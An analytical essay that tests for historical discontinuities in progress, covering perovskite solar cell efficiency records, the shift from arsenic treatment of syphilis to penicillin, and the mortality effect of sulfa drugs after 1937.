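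A test laboratory calculates a solar cell's efficiency from its voltage and current. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) lists a silicon cell that gives 0.745 volts with no current flowing and 42.6 milliamperes per square centimetre when short-circuited. No cell can deliver both at once, and this one's maximum output is 87.5 percent of their product, or 27.8 milliwatts per square centimetre. The test light supplies 100 milliwatts per square centimetre, so the efficiency is 27.8 percent.

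### What counts as a record

The best-known record series is the *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). It runs from 1976 to the present. Green's group has published its tables twice a year since 1993. Both include only results that a recognized test centre has confirmed at 25°C under a standard spectrum of light. Superconductivity has no such requirement, which is one reason false records lasted there. Keith Emery, who worked on NREL's record measurements, told pvbuzz that it is "very easy to unintentionally inflate the measurements". Confirmation isn't always independent, because some of the best cells come from NREL and Germany's Fraunhofer institute, which are themselves test centres. Green's tables mark those results as not externally measured.

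Area is the easiest measurement to get wrong. Suppose light leaks in from a strip 0.05 millimetres wide outside each edge of a square cell. A 28 percent cell would appear to reach 28.6 percent if its area were one square centimetre, and 30.6 percent if its area were 0.05 square centimetres. Green and colleagues require at least one square centimetre for an outright record and list notable smaller cells, down to 0.05 square centimetres, separately.

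Small differences between efficiency records are weak evidence of progress. The 27.8 percent silicon result has an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.4 percentage points, although two measurements at the same laboratory probably share much of that error. Changes in the test standard can also alter a record. The rated efficiency of a 1999 silicon cell rose from 24.7 to 25.0 percent when the standard solar spectrum changed in 2008.

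Neither series requires a cell to last. In the 2025 tables, footnotes to the perovskite records read "initial performance" or "stability not investigated".

### From 3.8 to 28 percent

Akihiro Kojima and colleagues in Japan reported the first perovskite solar cells in 2009, with an efficiency of 3.8 percent. They took an existing design, in which a dye on porous titanium dioxide absorbs light, and replaced the dye with perovskite. The liquid that carried charge through the cell also dissolved the perovskite, so the cells failed within minutes.

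In 2012 two groups replaced the liquid electrolyte with a solid. A group in South Korea and Switzerland reached 9.7 percent efficiency. A group led from Oxford reached 10.9 percent, and also replaced the titanium dioxide with an oxide that could not carry electrons. The cell worked better, which meant that the perovskite was transporting the charge itself. Researchers could then drop the porous scaffold and make a simple thin film.

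| Date | Perovskite efficiency |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.8% |
| 2012 | 10.9% |
| December 2013 | 16.2% |
| January 2019 | 24.2% |
| 2025 | 27.3% |
| 2026 | 28.0% |

Efficiency rose quickly for several reasons. Perovskites absorb light strongly, and their electrons travel a long way before defects trap them, even in imperfect films. Chemists can make a film from solution at low temperature, so a laboratory can try many recipes in a week. Researchers could also reuse device designs and test methods from older solar cells. The last value in the table is for a cell of only 0.05 square centimetres made at Hainan University. It comes from Version 68 of the efficiency tables, as reported in pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026).

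Silicon took 45 years to make efficiency gains similar to those perovskites made in ten. Bell Laboratories made a silicon cell of about 6 percent efficiency in 1954, and silicon reached 25 percent in 1999. It took another 27 years to pass 28 percent, reaching 28.04 percent in January 2026, according to China Daily's *Longi sets world records for silicon solar cell and module efficiency* (2026). This comparison is somewhat unfair to silicon, because silicon researchers had to invent much of the field as they went.

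The perovskite line on the chart shows no obvious jump, even against its own earlier trend. Record efficiency rose by about 2.4 percentage points a year between 2009 and 2012, so the 16.2 percent cell of 2013 was only about a year ahead of trend. Progress later slowed to about half a point a year and came in very small steps. According to PVTIME, one company, SolaEon, has broken the record twenty times in three years.

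### A steep line below the frontier

The overall record at any date is the highest efficiency that any line on the chart has reached. A new technology that starts far below the record can improve for years without changing it, as rare-earth magnets did while they caught up with alnico. When the technology passes the record, it raises it only by the part of its latest improvement that lies above the old value. If its improvements are small, the overall record may start to rise faster without jumping.

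Perovskites have not crossed yet. In the 2025 tables, the best cell with one absorbing material is a gallium arsenide cell from 2018, at 29.1 percent. A perovskite cell that passes it by half a point would in fact arrive late. The record for such cells rose from 27.6 percent in 2011 to 29.1 in 2018, or about 0.21 points a year. To be ten years ahead of that trend in 2028, a perovskite would have to reach

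29.1 + 0.21 × (10 + 10) ≈ 33.4 percent

which is almost the physical limit. Starting the trend from the 25 percent cells of 1990 lowers the requirement to about 32 percent, still four points above today's best perovskite.

Silicon is a more natural comparison because it dominates the market, and the two are nearly tied. *Huarou PV claims single-junction perovskite efficiency of 27.98%* (Peleg, 2026) reported a shareholder's statement that a perovskite cell had beaten every silicon cell for the first time. The comparison was with a 27.9 percent silicon cell from 2025, but LONGi had already reached 28.04 percent. *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (Bellini, 2026) reported that the company reached 28.29 percent in September. Size matters more than these fractions of a percentage point, since the silicon cell in Version 68 is more than 2,500 times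 as large as the perovskite one.

### Two materials in one cell

A tandem cell exceeds the single-material limit by stacking two absorbers. Perovskite on top absorbs the energetic visible light, producing a high voltage, and lets the infrared through to silicon underneath. The same current runs through both layers, and their voltages add. A 34.85 percent efficient tandem in the 2025 tables gives 2.0 volts, about 2.7 times the voltage of the silicon cell described above, at half the current. LONGi puts the theoretical limit for this combination at 43 percent.

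LONGi passed 33.7 percent efficiency in November 2023 with a tandem cell that reached 33.9 percent. The latest record is 35.5 percent, announced in July 2026 and certified by the European Solar Test Installation.

How far ahead of silicon is that? Tandems overtook silicon in 2018, so the fairest baseline is silicon's progress before then. Its record rose from 25.0 percent in 1999 to 26.7 in 2017, or 0.094 points a year:

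(35.5 − 26.7) ÷ 0.094 − 9 ≈ 84 years

| Tandem | Compared with | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 27.3% (2018) | Silicon trend from 1999 | 5 |
| 35.5% (2026) | Silicon trend from 1999 | 84 |
| 35.5% (2026) | The same, logarithmic | 69 |
| 35.5% (2026) | Silicon trend from 1954 | 18 |
| 35.5% (2026) | Best cell of any kind, 38.8% in 2013 | Still below it |

The scale hardly affects the lead because the values are so close together, but the starting date affects it a great deal. Silicon improved quickly between the 1950s and the 1990s, and including those years cuts the lead from 84 years to 18.

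I would not read the 84 literally, because silicon alone could never make that much progress. At its rate since 1999, it would reach its limit within about ten years, much as neodymium magnets reached theirs.

Tandems also gained their lead gradually. The two largest steps after 2018 both came in 2022, when tandem efficiency rose from 29.8 to 31.3 percent and then to 32.5 percent. If the slope is recalculated at each new record, as AI Impacts did for superconductors, these steps are about six and four years ahead of trend. If silicon's old slope is used throughout, they are about 15 and 13 years ahead, and both count as substantial. But the field was already improving faster than that old slope, so a change in rate describes tandems better than a series of jumps.

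Perovskite tandems have not raised the overall efficiency record. Cells that stack several layers of gallium arsenide and related compounds reached 38.8 percent in 2013 and 39.5 percent in 2021, and one reached 47.6 percent in 2022 under light concentrated 665 times. Even among cells with a silicon layer, a stack with two such compounds on top had reached 35.9 percent by February 2017. Manufacturers grow these layers slowly on costly crystals, so the cells have mostly been used in satellites and systems that concentrate sunlight. Perovskite could provide a similar boost cheaply, but efficiency records don't measure cost.

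### From record cells to panels

Solar cells are sold as modules, which are sealed panels of many connected cells. Spreading an even film over a large area is difficult, and the connections between cells take up space and waste some power. The values below are from Version 68.

| Type | Best cell | Best large module | Module area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% | 26.4% | 1.9 m² |
| Perovskite-silicon tandem | 35.2% | 29.4% | 1.7 m² |
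| Perovskite alone | 28.0% | 19.3% | 0.72 m² |

Perovskite cells are almost as efficient as silicon cells, but perovskite modules are seven percentage points behind silicon modules. The tandem's lead over silicon also shrinks, from seven points for cells to three for modules. But large tandem modules are improving quickly. The best one in the 2025 tables had an efficiency of 26.9 percent, measured in June 2024.

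In November 2026 the Chinese company UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales announced an efficiency of 19.6 percent for a perovskite module of 2.81 square metres. Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026) reports that Fraunhofer tested the module, but that the world-record claim is the company's own. The same partners had reached 23.5 percent on a 30-centimetre square earlier in the year, so the larger module would rank lower on a chart of best efficiencies.

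### How long the panels last

Silicon modules typically lose about half a percent of their output a year, and manufacturers guarantee them for 25 years or more. Over 25 years, a 29.4 percent efficient tandem module would deliver more energy per square metre than a 26.4 percent efficient silicon module ageing at that rate only if the tandem lost less than about 1.4 percent of its output a year.

Recent laboratory results are still far from demonstrating a 25-year life. In July 2026, Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) described a tandem of perovskite and an organic material, certified at 28.04 percent, that kept 90 percent of its efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. If the light was as strong as full sun, the cell received about as much as a panel at a sunny site gets in four months. The result can't be reliably extrapolated to 25 years,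 because the loss may slow after the first few hundred hours and a silicon tandem may age differently. But continuous light doesn't reproduce the nights, frost and damp that a roof panel has to survive.

That cell's designers were trying to solve a problem common to many tandems. The top layer needs both iodine and bromine to get the right bandgap, but the two tend to separate under light, which lowers the voltage. They added a molecule that slows the separation while the film forms, then changes under light into another molecule that holds the ions in place.

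The efficiency chart does not always show this kind of progress. *Bilayer approach ramps performance of all-perovskite triple-junction solar cells* (Thipe, 2026) reported an unusually durable cell with three perovskite layers. Its efficiency was 27.3 percent, below that of the best single-layer cell. One way to account for both efficiency and durability is to measure the energy a cell delivers during an ageing test. *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)* (2026), an annual survey, includes this measure alongside efficiency.

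### Cost per watt

Most buyers care less about efficiency than about what a watt of capacity costs:

cost per watt = cost per square metre ÷ (1,000 × efficiency)

At $60 per square metre, a 24 percent efficient module costs 25 cents a watt. A 30 percent efficient module can cost $75 per square metre and still cost 25 cents a watt. Higher efficiency also saves on land, frames and labour, which the module price doesn't include.

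Adjusted for inflation, the average module price fell from about $106 a watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, about 12 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond, who used solar modules as their main forecasting example, found a steady decline of about 10 percent a year since 1980. Prices stalled in the mid-2000s, when purified silicon was scarce, and then dropped steeply. Much of that drop returned prices to the old trend, so it scores low under a formula that subtracts the years of waiting.

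Efficiency explains only a small part of the decline in price per watt. Commercial modules became roughly twice as efficient over the period, which alone would have halved the price, but it fell about 280-fold. The rest of the decline came from cheaper silicon, thinner wafers and much larger factories, and perovskites played almost no part.

On this metric the tandem has almost no lead. The best large tandem module produces 11 percent more power per square metre than the best silicon one. If both cost the same per square metre to make, which is optimistic for a panel with extra layers, the tandem's price per watt would be about 10 percent lower. At their historical rate of decline, module prices fall that much in less than a year.

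## Syphilis treatment from Salvarsan to penicillin

Syphilis is a bacterial infection that spreads mainly through sex and can pass from a pregnant woman to her child. Doctors treated it with mercury for about four centuries, with arsenic compounds from 1910 and with penicillin from 1943. How much penicillin improved on earlier treatments depends on the measure. American syphilis deaths did not drop suddenly when it was introduced, but the share of patients cured among all who started treatment may have reached a level about 60 years ahead of the earlier trend.

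### From mercury to penicillin

Syphilis usually begins with a painless sore (the primary stage), followed weeks later by a rash (the secondary stage). The disease is most infectious during these two stages. The sore and rash clear up without treatment, and the infection then becomes latent, detectable only by a blood test. In some patients it later damages the heart, arteries or brain, often decades after they caught it.

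In *The Treatment of Syphilis*, Ayres (1902) saw no hope of eradicating the disease unless patients took a full dose of mercury constantly for about three years. Mercury could damage nerves and kidneys and make teeth fall out, and many doctors doubted that it worked.

After two German scientists identified the bacterium that causes syphilis in 1905, Paul Ehrlich looked for a chemical that would kill it in a single dose. He called such a drug a "magic bullet", according to the James Lind Library's *Paul Ehrlich and studies of the effects of dyes on infectious organisms*. His arsenic compound, Salvarsan, appeared in 1910. *110 Cases of Syphilis Treated by the Ehrlich-Hata Method* (1911) reported that secondary rashes usually vanished within four to twelve days.

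But the disease often came back. In a 1943 review reprinted in the US Office of War Information's *Syphilis* (1945), John Stokes and colleagues reported infectious relapses in 64 percent of patients who had one to four arsenic injections and in 14 percent of those who had five to nine. Adding a heavy metal, usually bismuth, lowered these figures to 45 and 9 percent. By 1935, about 25 years after Salvarsan was introduced, a League of Nations study had led doctors to treat early syphilis with long courses of arsenic and a heavy metal, which made the cure dependable. The American version of this treatment lasted more than a year.

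Doctors treated general paresis, a late form of syphilis that destroys the brain, by giving patients malaria. The fever held back the syphilis, and the malaria was easier to treat. MDedge cites a 1931 medical text that reported full remissions in 27.5 percent of 2,356 patients.

In 1943, John Mahoney and colleagues at a US Public Health Service hospital gave penicillin to four men with early syphilis, injecting it every few hours for eight days. Time reported that they examined the men again six years later and pronounced them cured.

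### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looked for abrupt changes in syphilis cases and deaths, in the effectiveness of treatment, and in its full burden on patients, including expense, suffering and time.

| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Reported US cases | Largest change worth 4 years of progress, in 1944 |
| US death rate | Largest change worth 5 years, around 1940 |
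| Cure rate among those who finish treatment | Above 90% with arsenic and bismuth, and not clearly higher with penicillin |
| Patients who receive a curative dose | Perhaps a quarter before penicillin, nearly all after |
| Length of treatment | About a year before penicillin, about eight days after |

The group tentatively found no large jump in the full cost of treatment either, because Salvarsan had been a huge improvement only three decades earlier. The group did not score the changes in the last two rows, although they are by far the largest.

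### Cures among patients who finish

For cure rates, AI Impacts relied on a 1962 review by R. R. Willcox. It used 85 percent for penicillin after the drug became the main treatment in 1944, and compared this with over 90 percent for arsenic and bismuth. But in the passage it quotes from Willcox, the share of patients treated with penicillin who had a negative blood test after 11 months fell from 85 percent before May 1944 to 60 percent after that date.

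Doctors noticed the decline at the time. Time's *Medicine, May 6, 1946* reported that researchers had spot-checked hundreds of recently treated patients and found penicillin "losing its wallop". One likely reason is that manufacturers had changed their product. *Commercial Penicillin*, a newspaper item, summarized a joint statement by American health agencies that the commercial drug was a mixture of four forms, G, X, F and K. Much of it contained K, which the body destroys quickly. Willcox also mentions success rates of 80 to 85 percent for a course of eight daily injections, so 85 percent is still a fair figure for a good penicillin treatment.

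Other early results were no better than those for arsenic. *Time* reported that Margaret Merrell of Johns Hopkins University had collected the records of 15,000 patients and found that 25 to 30 percent still had positive blood tests 20 months after penicillin. The US Public Health Service's 1948 *VD Fact Sheet* compared five penicillin schedules for secondary syphilis. Doctors had treated roughly 13 to 24 percent of patients again within 12 to 15 months, depending on the schedule, though some of those patients had probably been reinfected.

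The figures for the two drugs measure slightly different things, because a blood test can stay positive after the disease has gone. In a study of 551 Johns Hopkins patients re-examined at least five years after arsenic treatment, about 15 percent of those with satisfactory results still tested positive. Penicillin's true cure rate may therefore have been higher than its blood tests suggested. The arsenic figure is biased in the drug's favor, because the patients who completed a year of injections were those who could tolerate it. On this metric, there is little reason to think that penicillin was a large advance and no reason to think that it was ten years ahead.

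### Cures among everyone who starts

Far more patients completed treatment with penicillin than with arsenic. Willcox's figure of one quarter for arsenic comes from a single paper, but the US Public Health Service gives a similar one. Only 30 percent of patients with early syphilis who entered clinics for routine treatment received the minimum course of 20 arsenic injections with a heavy metal. Among hospital patients on penicillin, 99 percent finished the course.

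If a quarter of patients finish treatment with arsenic and bismuth and 90 percent of those recover, the treatment cures about 22 percent of everyone who starts. Penicillin cures about 85 percent because nearly everyone finishes. In *Penicillin and syphilis*, Grace (2015) estimated that a fourfold gain like this would be worth at least thirty years of progress. She assumed that both treatments cured most patients who finished, that many of the others would die, and that little had improved since Salvarsan.

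She was puzzled that so many patients abandoned treatment for a disease that killed between 8 and 58 percent of untreated patients. The findings of Stokes and colleagues explain much of this. Citing a long Norwegian record of untreated patients, they estimated that 40 percent recovered without treatment and that a little treatment raised this by 20 to 30 percentage points. One or two injections also usually stopped the visible sores from being infectious. A patient who felt well after a month of painful injections, and knew that the drug occasionally killed people, was taking less of a risk by leaving than the death rates suggest.

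If 60 percent of the patients who dropped out recovered anyway, the old treatment's success rate was about 67 percent rather than 22. The table compares the two ways of counting. It dates arsenic and bismuth to 1935 and penicillin to 1944, and counts mercury in 1910 as no better than no treatment.

| What counts as a cure | Mercury, 1910 | Arsenic and bismuth, 1935 | Penicillin, 1944 | Years ahead |
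|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients who finish can be cured | 0% | 22.5% | 85% | 60 |
| The same, with the poorer penicillin results | 0% | 22.5% | 60% | 33 |
| Patients who recover after dropping out also count | 40% | 67.5% | 85% | 7 |

In the first row, the success rate rose by 22.5 points in 25 years, or 0.9 a year. Nine years after 1935, penicillin added 62.5 points, equal to 69 years of progress at that rate. Penicillin is still ahead of the trend even if recent progress had also been impressive, as AI Impacts points out, because the trend already includes the whole gain from Salvarsan.

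Thirty years is therefore a reasonable estimate if every patient who dropped out counts as a failure. That is too harsh as a measure of health, but the third row is probably too generous, because the 40 percent refers to people who escaped serious harm over many years, a looser standard than a negative blood test soon after treatment. The answer probably lies between 7 and 60 years, but it isn't robust, because the trend has only two points and mercury's success rate is a guess.

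### Arsenic in five days

During the 1930s, doctors in New York developed a slow intravenous drip that delivered a full course of arsenic in five days. This was faster than the eight-day penicillin treatment, but the usual comparison of penicillin with year-long treatment leaves it out. In one series, a single course of the drip gave satisfactory results in 81 percent of patients, and repeating it in 15 cases raised the total to about 88 percent. Another group estimated a rate of at least 85 percent.

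Before penicillin, doctors could shorten arsenic treatment only by making it more dangerous. Stokes and colleagues estimated one death in roughly 2,000 to 2,800 patients for the long courses, and about one in 1,500 for courses of ten to twelve weeks. The drip killed between one in 200 and one in 300, a risk they thought only an emergency justified, because slower treatment could achieve the same results more safely.

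Penicillin largely ended this trade-off. The US Public Health Service recorded no deaths among 45,734 patients who received penicillin alone. The true risk of death was therefore very probably below one in 15,000, at least fifty times lower than with the drip.

Treatment length by itself is a poor metric for this advance. If a course took three years in 1901, one year in 1935 and eight days in 1943, penicillin was about 9 years ahead of a linear trend and 110 years ahead of a logarithmic one. If the series includes the five-day drip, penicillin was not the shortest treatment. The cure rate among everyone who starts treatment has the same problem, because most patients could presumably finish five days of the drip in hospital.

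Penicillin would probably get its best score on a metric that combined speed and safety, such as the risk of death in a treatment lasting under two weeks. But critics could easily say the metric was chosen to fit the drug. Ehrlich had hoped for a single-dose cure, but no treatment lasting under two weeks worked reliably until the five-day drip, so there is hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate.

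### Reported cases

AI Impacts' data on reported syphilis cases begin in 1941 and show a fall of about 80 percent over fifteen years. The three years of data before penicillin are too few to establish a trend, particularly as cases rose in 1943. No annual fall after penicillin was larger than the 1943 rise.

Total case counts are also misleading because they mix new infections with old ones. Reported civilian cases in the continental United States fell from about 565,000 in the year ending June 1943 to 373,000 in the year ending June 1947, according to the US Public Health Service. About two thirds of that fall was in late cases, which were usually years old. Better treatment of new patients could not have removed those cases so quickly. A more likely cause is a decline in testing, since the wartime draft had required blood tests for millions of men. Among the first two million tested, about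 45 in every thousand were positive.

Primary and secondary cases, which reflect recent infections, rose from about 77,000 in the year to June 1945 to 106,500 two years later. Penicillin was spreading through American clinics during this period, but soldiers were also returning from the war. An analyst using early syphilis as the metric would have seen progress reverse just as the new drug arrived. The disease eventually became rare. In England in 1972, only about one man in 10,000 and one woman in 30,000 attended a clinic with syphilis, according to the Office of Health Economics' *Venereal Diseases* (1974).

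Salvarsan may have reduced syphilis infections about as much as penicillin did. In the 1920s the dermatologist Josef Jadassohn sent out an international questionnaire about Salvarsan's effects. The replies suggested that new cases had fallen by 75 to 80 percent in Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands, by half in Denmark and by a quarter in Norway. These are rough estimates, and the end of the First World War probably accounts for some of the decline. But the highest estimates match the fall in American cases after 1941, which took a similar number of years.

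Salvarsan also followed a slower trend than penicillin did. If mercury treatment had hardly improved in four hundred years, even a modest gain would put Salvarsan centuries ahead of that trend. It may therefore be the better candidate for a large discontinuity, although no one seems to have the earlier cure rates needed to calculate it.

### Why deaths could not drop sharply

The American death rate from syphilis was 15.9 per 100,000 in 1938, 12.1 in 1943 and 10.7 in 1945. It fell by about 0.76 a year before penicillin was widely available and by 0.70 a year just afterwards.

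A sharp drop in syphilis deaths was almost impossible because of the long delay between infection and death. Suppose that deaths occur evenly over the period from 10 to 30 years after infection, and that doctors cured every new patient from 1944 on. Annual deaths would not change until 1954, then would fall each year by 5 percent of their original level, reaching zero in 1974. The death rate was already falling faster than that before penicillin, by about 6 percent of its 1943 level each year, so even a perfect cure for new infections would not have produced a discontinuity.

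Penicillin could reduce deaths somewhat sooner by stopping the disease in people who had carried it for years, but it could not repair arteries or brains that syphilis had already damaged.

AI Impacts found it strange that deaths began to decline before penicillin. It pointed to the national campaign of testing, treatment and public education that Surgeon General Thomas Parran launched in 1938. The campaign could have saved some people with older infections, but most of the deaths it prevented by curing new infections would have come much later. Given the same delay, if Salvarsan reduced serious infections in the 1910s and 1920s, deaths should have started falling in the 1930s and 1940s. Salvarsan may therefore have caused part of the decline that people credit to penicillin.

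Until 1949, when a death certificate listed several causes, American statisticians used fixed priority rules to choose one. That year they began to rely on the doctor's judgement of the underlying cause instead. Doctors often listed syphilis alongside heart disease, so a fall in recorded syphilis deaths around 1949 could partly reflect the new method.

### Deaths among infants

Infant deaths are a better test of a sudden effect because they would show it with little delay. The US Public Health Service reported that penicillin, even when started in the last three months of pregnancy, was several times as effective at protecting the child as weekly arsenic and heavy-metal injections begun after the fifth month.

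Infant deaths from syphilis fell most before any pregnant woman had received penicillin for the disease, from 0.79 per 1,000 live births in 1933 to 0.41 in 1941. By 1945 the rate was 0.25. The yearly decline had slowed slightly, from 0.048 to 0.04, but it had sped up as a proportion of the remaining deaths. Wider testing and arsenic treatment of pregnant women probably explain most of the earlier fall. Penicillin was still scarce for much of the period to 1945, so a fair test would need figures for the late 1940s. The 1945 rate was already so low, however, that eliminating the remaining deaths would have equalled only about five years of progress at the pace of the 1930s.

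### The return of syphilis

Penicillin still cures syphilis, but reported infections in the United States rose from a low around 2000 until the early 2020s. Possible causes include less funding for clinics, less condom use, and effective HIV treatment, which may have made people less afraid of unprotected sex.

US cases of primary and secondary syphilis fell by nearly 22 percent in 2024, the second annual decline in a row, according to provisional CDC figures. In CIDRAP's *CDC data show declines in sexually transmitted infections, rise in newborn syphilis*, the agency attributes the recent fall in sexually transmitted infections to greater awareness, better and more convenient tests, and the antibiotic doxycycline, taken within 72 hours of unprotected sex. Healthbeat's *Are STIs truly declining, or is our data just not very good?* (2025) raises the possibility that weak data account for some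 of the change.

Newborn cases rose for the twelfth year in a row in 2024, reaching nearly 4,000, compared with 495 in 2015. A pregnant woman can pass on syphilis at any stage of the disease, including years after she caught it, so newborn cases can keep rising for a time after new infections start to fall.

AI Impacts' formula cannot produce a sensible score for the 2024 decline in infectious syphilis cases. Cases had been rising for most of the previous two decades, so the past rate of progress was negative, and dividing an improvement by a negative rate gives a negative score, as if the decline were a setback.

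## Sulfa drugs and the fall in deaths after 1937

Sulfa drugs were the first medicines that worked well against many common bacterial infections. American doctors began using them widely in 1937, and by 1943 US maternal mortality, the rate at which women die from pregnancy or childbirth, had fallen 57 percent from its 1936 level. It was already falling before the drugs arrived, so they account for only part of the drop. The best-known study attributes a 24 to 36 percent reduction in maternal mortality to them. Converting that reduction into years of progress at the earlier rate is harder, because maternal mortality had barely improved over the long run.

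### From a red dye to a cheap drug

At the German company Bayer, Gerhard Domagk ran a laboratory that tested new dyes as medicines. Like Ehrlich, he hoped that a chemical that stained bacteria might also kill them inside the body. In December 1932 he gave a red dye, later named Prontosil, to 12 of 26 mice he had infected with streptococci. All 12 survived, and the other 14 died within four days. Domagk normally tested a dye in mice only after it had worked against bacteria in the laboratory, which this one had not. The historian Irvine Loudon, who tells the story in the James Lind Library's *The use of historical controls and concurrent controls to assess the effects of sulphonamides* (2002), could not find out why Domagk made an exception.

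Domagk published his results in 1935. Researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris soon suggested that the dye worked only in living animals because the body splits it in two. The active half is a colourless chemical called sulfanilamide. A chemist had made sulfanilamide for his doctoral thesis in 1908 and published its structure, so no company could patent it. Many firms began selling it cheaply, and a survey in December 1937 found that British family doctors were already using sulfa drugs widely. Few drugs have spread so fast, so this one had an unusually good chance of causing a sudden change in national death rates.

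Sulfanilamide resembles a molecule that bacteria use to make folic acid, a vitamin they need to copy their DNA. It blocks the enzyme that uses this molecule, so the bacteria stop multiplying and the immune system can clear them. Human cells get their folic acid from food and do not need the enzyme. Penicillin kills bacteria outright. In *Penicillin Treatment in Obstetrics and Gynaecology*, Hurley (1972) thought this difference was why deaths from infection after childbirth at her London hospital fell to zero only once doctors had penicillin.

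### Childbed fever at Queen Charlotte's

Leonard Colebrook and Meave Kenny first tried Prontosil against childbed fever, an infection of the womb and birth canal, at that same hospital, Queen Charlotte's. *Streptococcus pyogenes* caused nearly all the fatal cases, and women often caught it from a doctor or midwife who carried it without symptoms. From January 1936 Colebrook and Kenny gave the drug to the most severe cases, and later to every patient with a streptococcal infection. They compared the results with those of earlier patients at the hospital, who served as historical controls.

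| Patients with streptococcal childbed fever | Cases | Deaths | Case fatality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two groups before Prontosil | 76 | 19 | 25% |
| First Prontosil group (1936) | 38 | 3 | 8% |
| Second Prontosil group (1936) | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Sulfanilamide group (1937) | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The results from the first group alone were not conclusive. Ten of the 38 patients treated just before this group had died. If Prontosil had no effect, a difference in deaths at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Colebrook and Kenny claimed only an "impression" of benefit, "subject to confirmation by further experience". Adding the second group makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

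Historical controls can mislead however many patients are treated, because the patients or the disease may have changed. In June 1936 Colebrook asked other London hospitals to send him their cases, and he acknowledged that some women in the second group were only mildly ill. But 14 of them were severely ill, most with bacteria in their blood, and all 14 survived. In 1932, according to Hurley, 98 percent of the hospital's patients with *S. pyogenes* in their blood had died. Even if each of the 14 women had only a 50 percent chance of dying without the drug, the chance of all of them surviving without it would have been about one in 16,000.

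Colebrook worried mainly that streptococci were becoming less dangerous. He found signs of this at some other hospitals, but not enough to explain his results. At Queen Charlotte's, the case fatality rate for all childbed infections was 11.2 percent in 1932 and 11.1 percent in 1935, then dropped to 4.9 percent in 1937.

Loudon argues that Colebrook could not ethically have withheld the drug from some patients to create a comparison group, and that the effect was so dramatic that he didn't need one. Researchers studying milder diseases did need comparison groups. Two trials in scarlet fever compared treated and untreated patients at the same time and found no benefit, even though the same bacterium causes that disease. Loudon suggests that if the first trials had been in scarlet fever alone, doctors might have dismissed the drugs as unimportant.

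### Comparing treatable with untreatable diseases

Colebrook's results come from women treated in a specialist hospital. The drug's effect on a whole country also depends on how many patients got it and how soon. Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, estimated that effect for the United States by comparing causes of death that sulfa drugs could treat with causes they could not, such as tuberculosis.

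As in an interrupted time series, the trend in deaths from each cause can change in both level and slope in 1937. Any change in deaths from diseases that sulfa drugs could not treat must have had another cause, so the analyst subtracts it from the change in deaths from treatable diseases. The difference measures the drugs' effect if both groups would otherwise have departed from their earlier trends by the same amount.

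A crude comparison needs only four numbers from the official series, *Live Births, Deaths, Infant Deaths, and Maternal Deaths*. Between 1936 and 1943, tuberculosis deaths fell 24 percent, from 55.9 to 42.5 per 100,000 people. If maternal mortality had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 56.8 to 43.2 deaths per 10,000 births. It actually fell to 24.5, which is 43 percent below that projected rate. Starting from 1937 instead gives a gap of 37 percent, because it leaves out the drop between 1936 and 1937.

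The full method uses every year of data, and separating level from slope shows how the effect built up. In logarithms, the effect by 1943 is

level break + 6 × slope break

after subtracting the breaks in the untreatable causes. With an invented level break of −0.10 and a slope break of −0.04 a year, the total is −0.34, so mortality in 1943 is about 29 percent lower than it would have been. The slope matters because doctors took time to adopt the drugs, and because chemists kept producing new ones. Trials of sulfapyridine against pneumonia, for instance, began to appear only in 1938.

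| Cause of death | Reduction due to sulfa drugs, 1937–43 |
|---|---|
| Maternal mortality | 24–36% |
| Pneumonia | 17–32% |
| Scarlet fever | 52–65% |
| All deaths | 2–3% |

Jayachandran and colleagues also estimate that the drugs added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy, roughly the long-run gain over two or three years in the longest-lived countries.

Pneumonia accounts for most of the lives saved, although sulfa drugs became famous for treating childbed fever. About 7,600 American women died from pregnancy or childbirth in 1943, so a reduction of 24 to 36 percent means the drugs saved some 2,400 to 4,300. Influenza and pneumonia killed about 90,000 people that year. If the pneumonia estimate applies to that whole category, the drugs prevented 18,000 to 42,000 deaths.

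The scarlet fever estimate is the largest and probably the least secure. In England and Wales, the death rate from the disease had halved about every ten years since the 1870s, from 720 per million people to 11 in the 1930s. If American deaths were falling at a similar pace, they would have dropped by about a third between 1937 and 1943 without any new drug, so the estimate depends heavily on projecting the earlier decline correctly. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the two trials that found no benefit. The trials may have missed a benefit because so few patients were dying, or the drugs may have worked mainly on complications such as pneumonia.

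### Other reasons deaths might have fallen

A comparison with tuberculosis removes influences that affected both diseases about equally, which might include better food or the recovery from the Depression, but not changes specific to childbirth. Cleaner deliveries or a move to better hospitals would have reduced maternal deaths without affecting tuberculosis deaths, and the estimated effect of the drugs would have included that reduction.

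Streptococci caused 34 to 37 percent of the childbed infections treated at Queen Charlotte's from 1932 to 1938, with no downward trend. This does not fit the claim in one medical review, *Group A Streptococcal Puerperal Sepsis*, that aseptic technique and better management of labour had made streptococcal infections after childbirth rare even before sulfa drugs. In addition, better hygiene works by preventing infections, whereas the striking change at the hospital was that far fewer infected women died.

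The effect of blood transfusion is harder to separate from that of the drugs in the American figures. The first blood bank in an American hospital opened in Chicago in 1937, the same year that sulfa drugs came into wide use, and transfusions save women who bleed heavily in labour. A better test would compare maternal deaths from infection with those from bleeding. British statistics allow part of this comparison because they count childbed fever separately. In England and Wales it killed 19.5 women per 10,000 births in 1934 and 5.4 in 1940, and transfusion can explain little of that fall.

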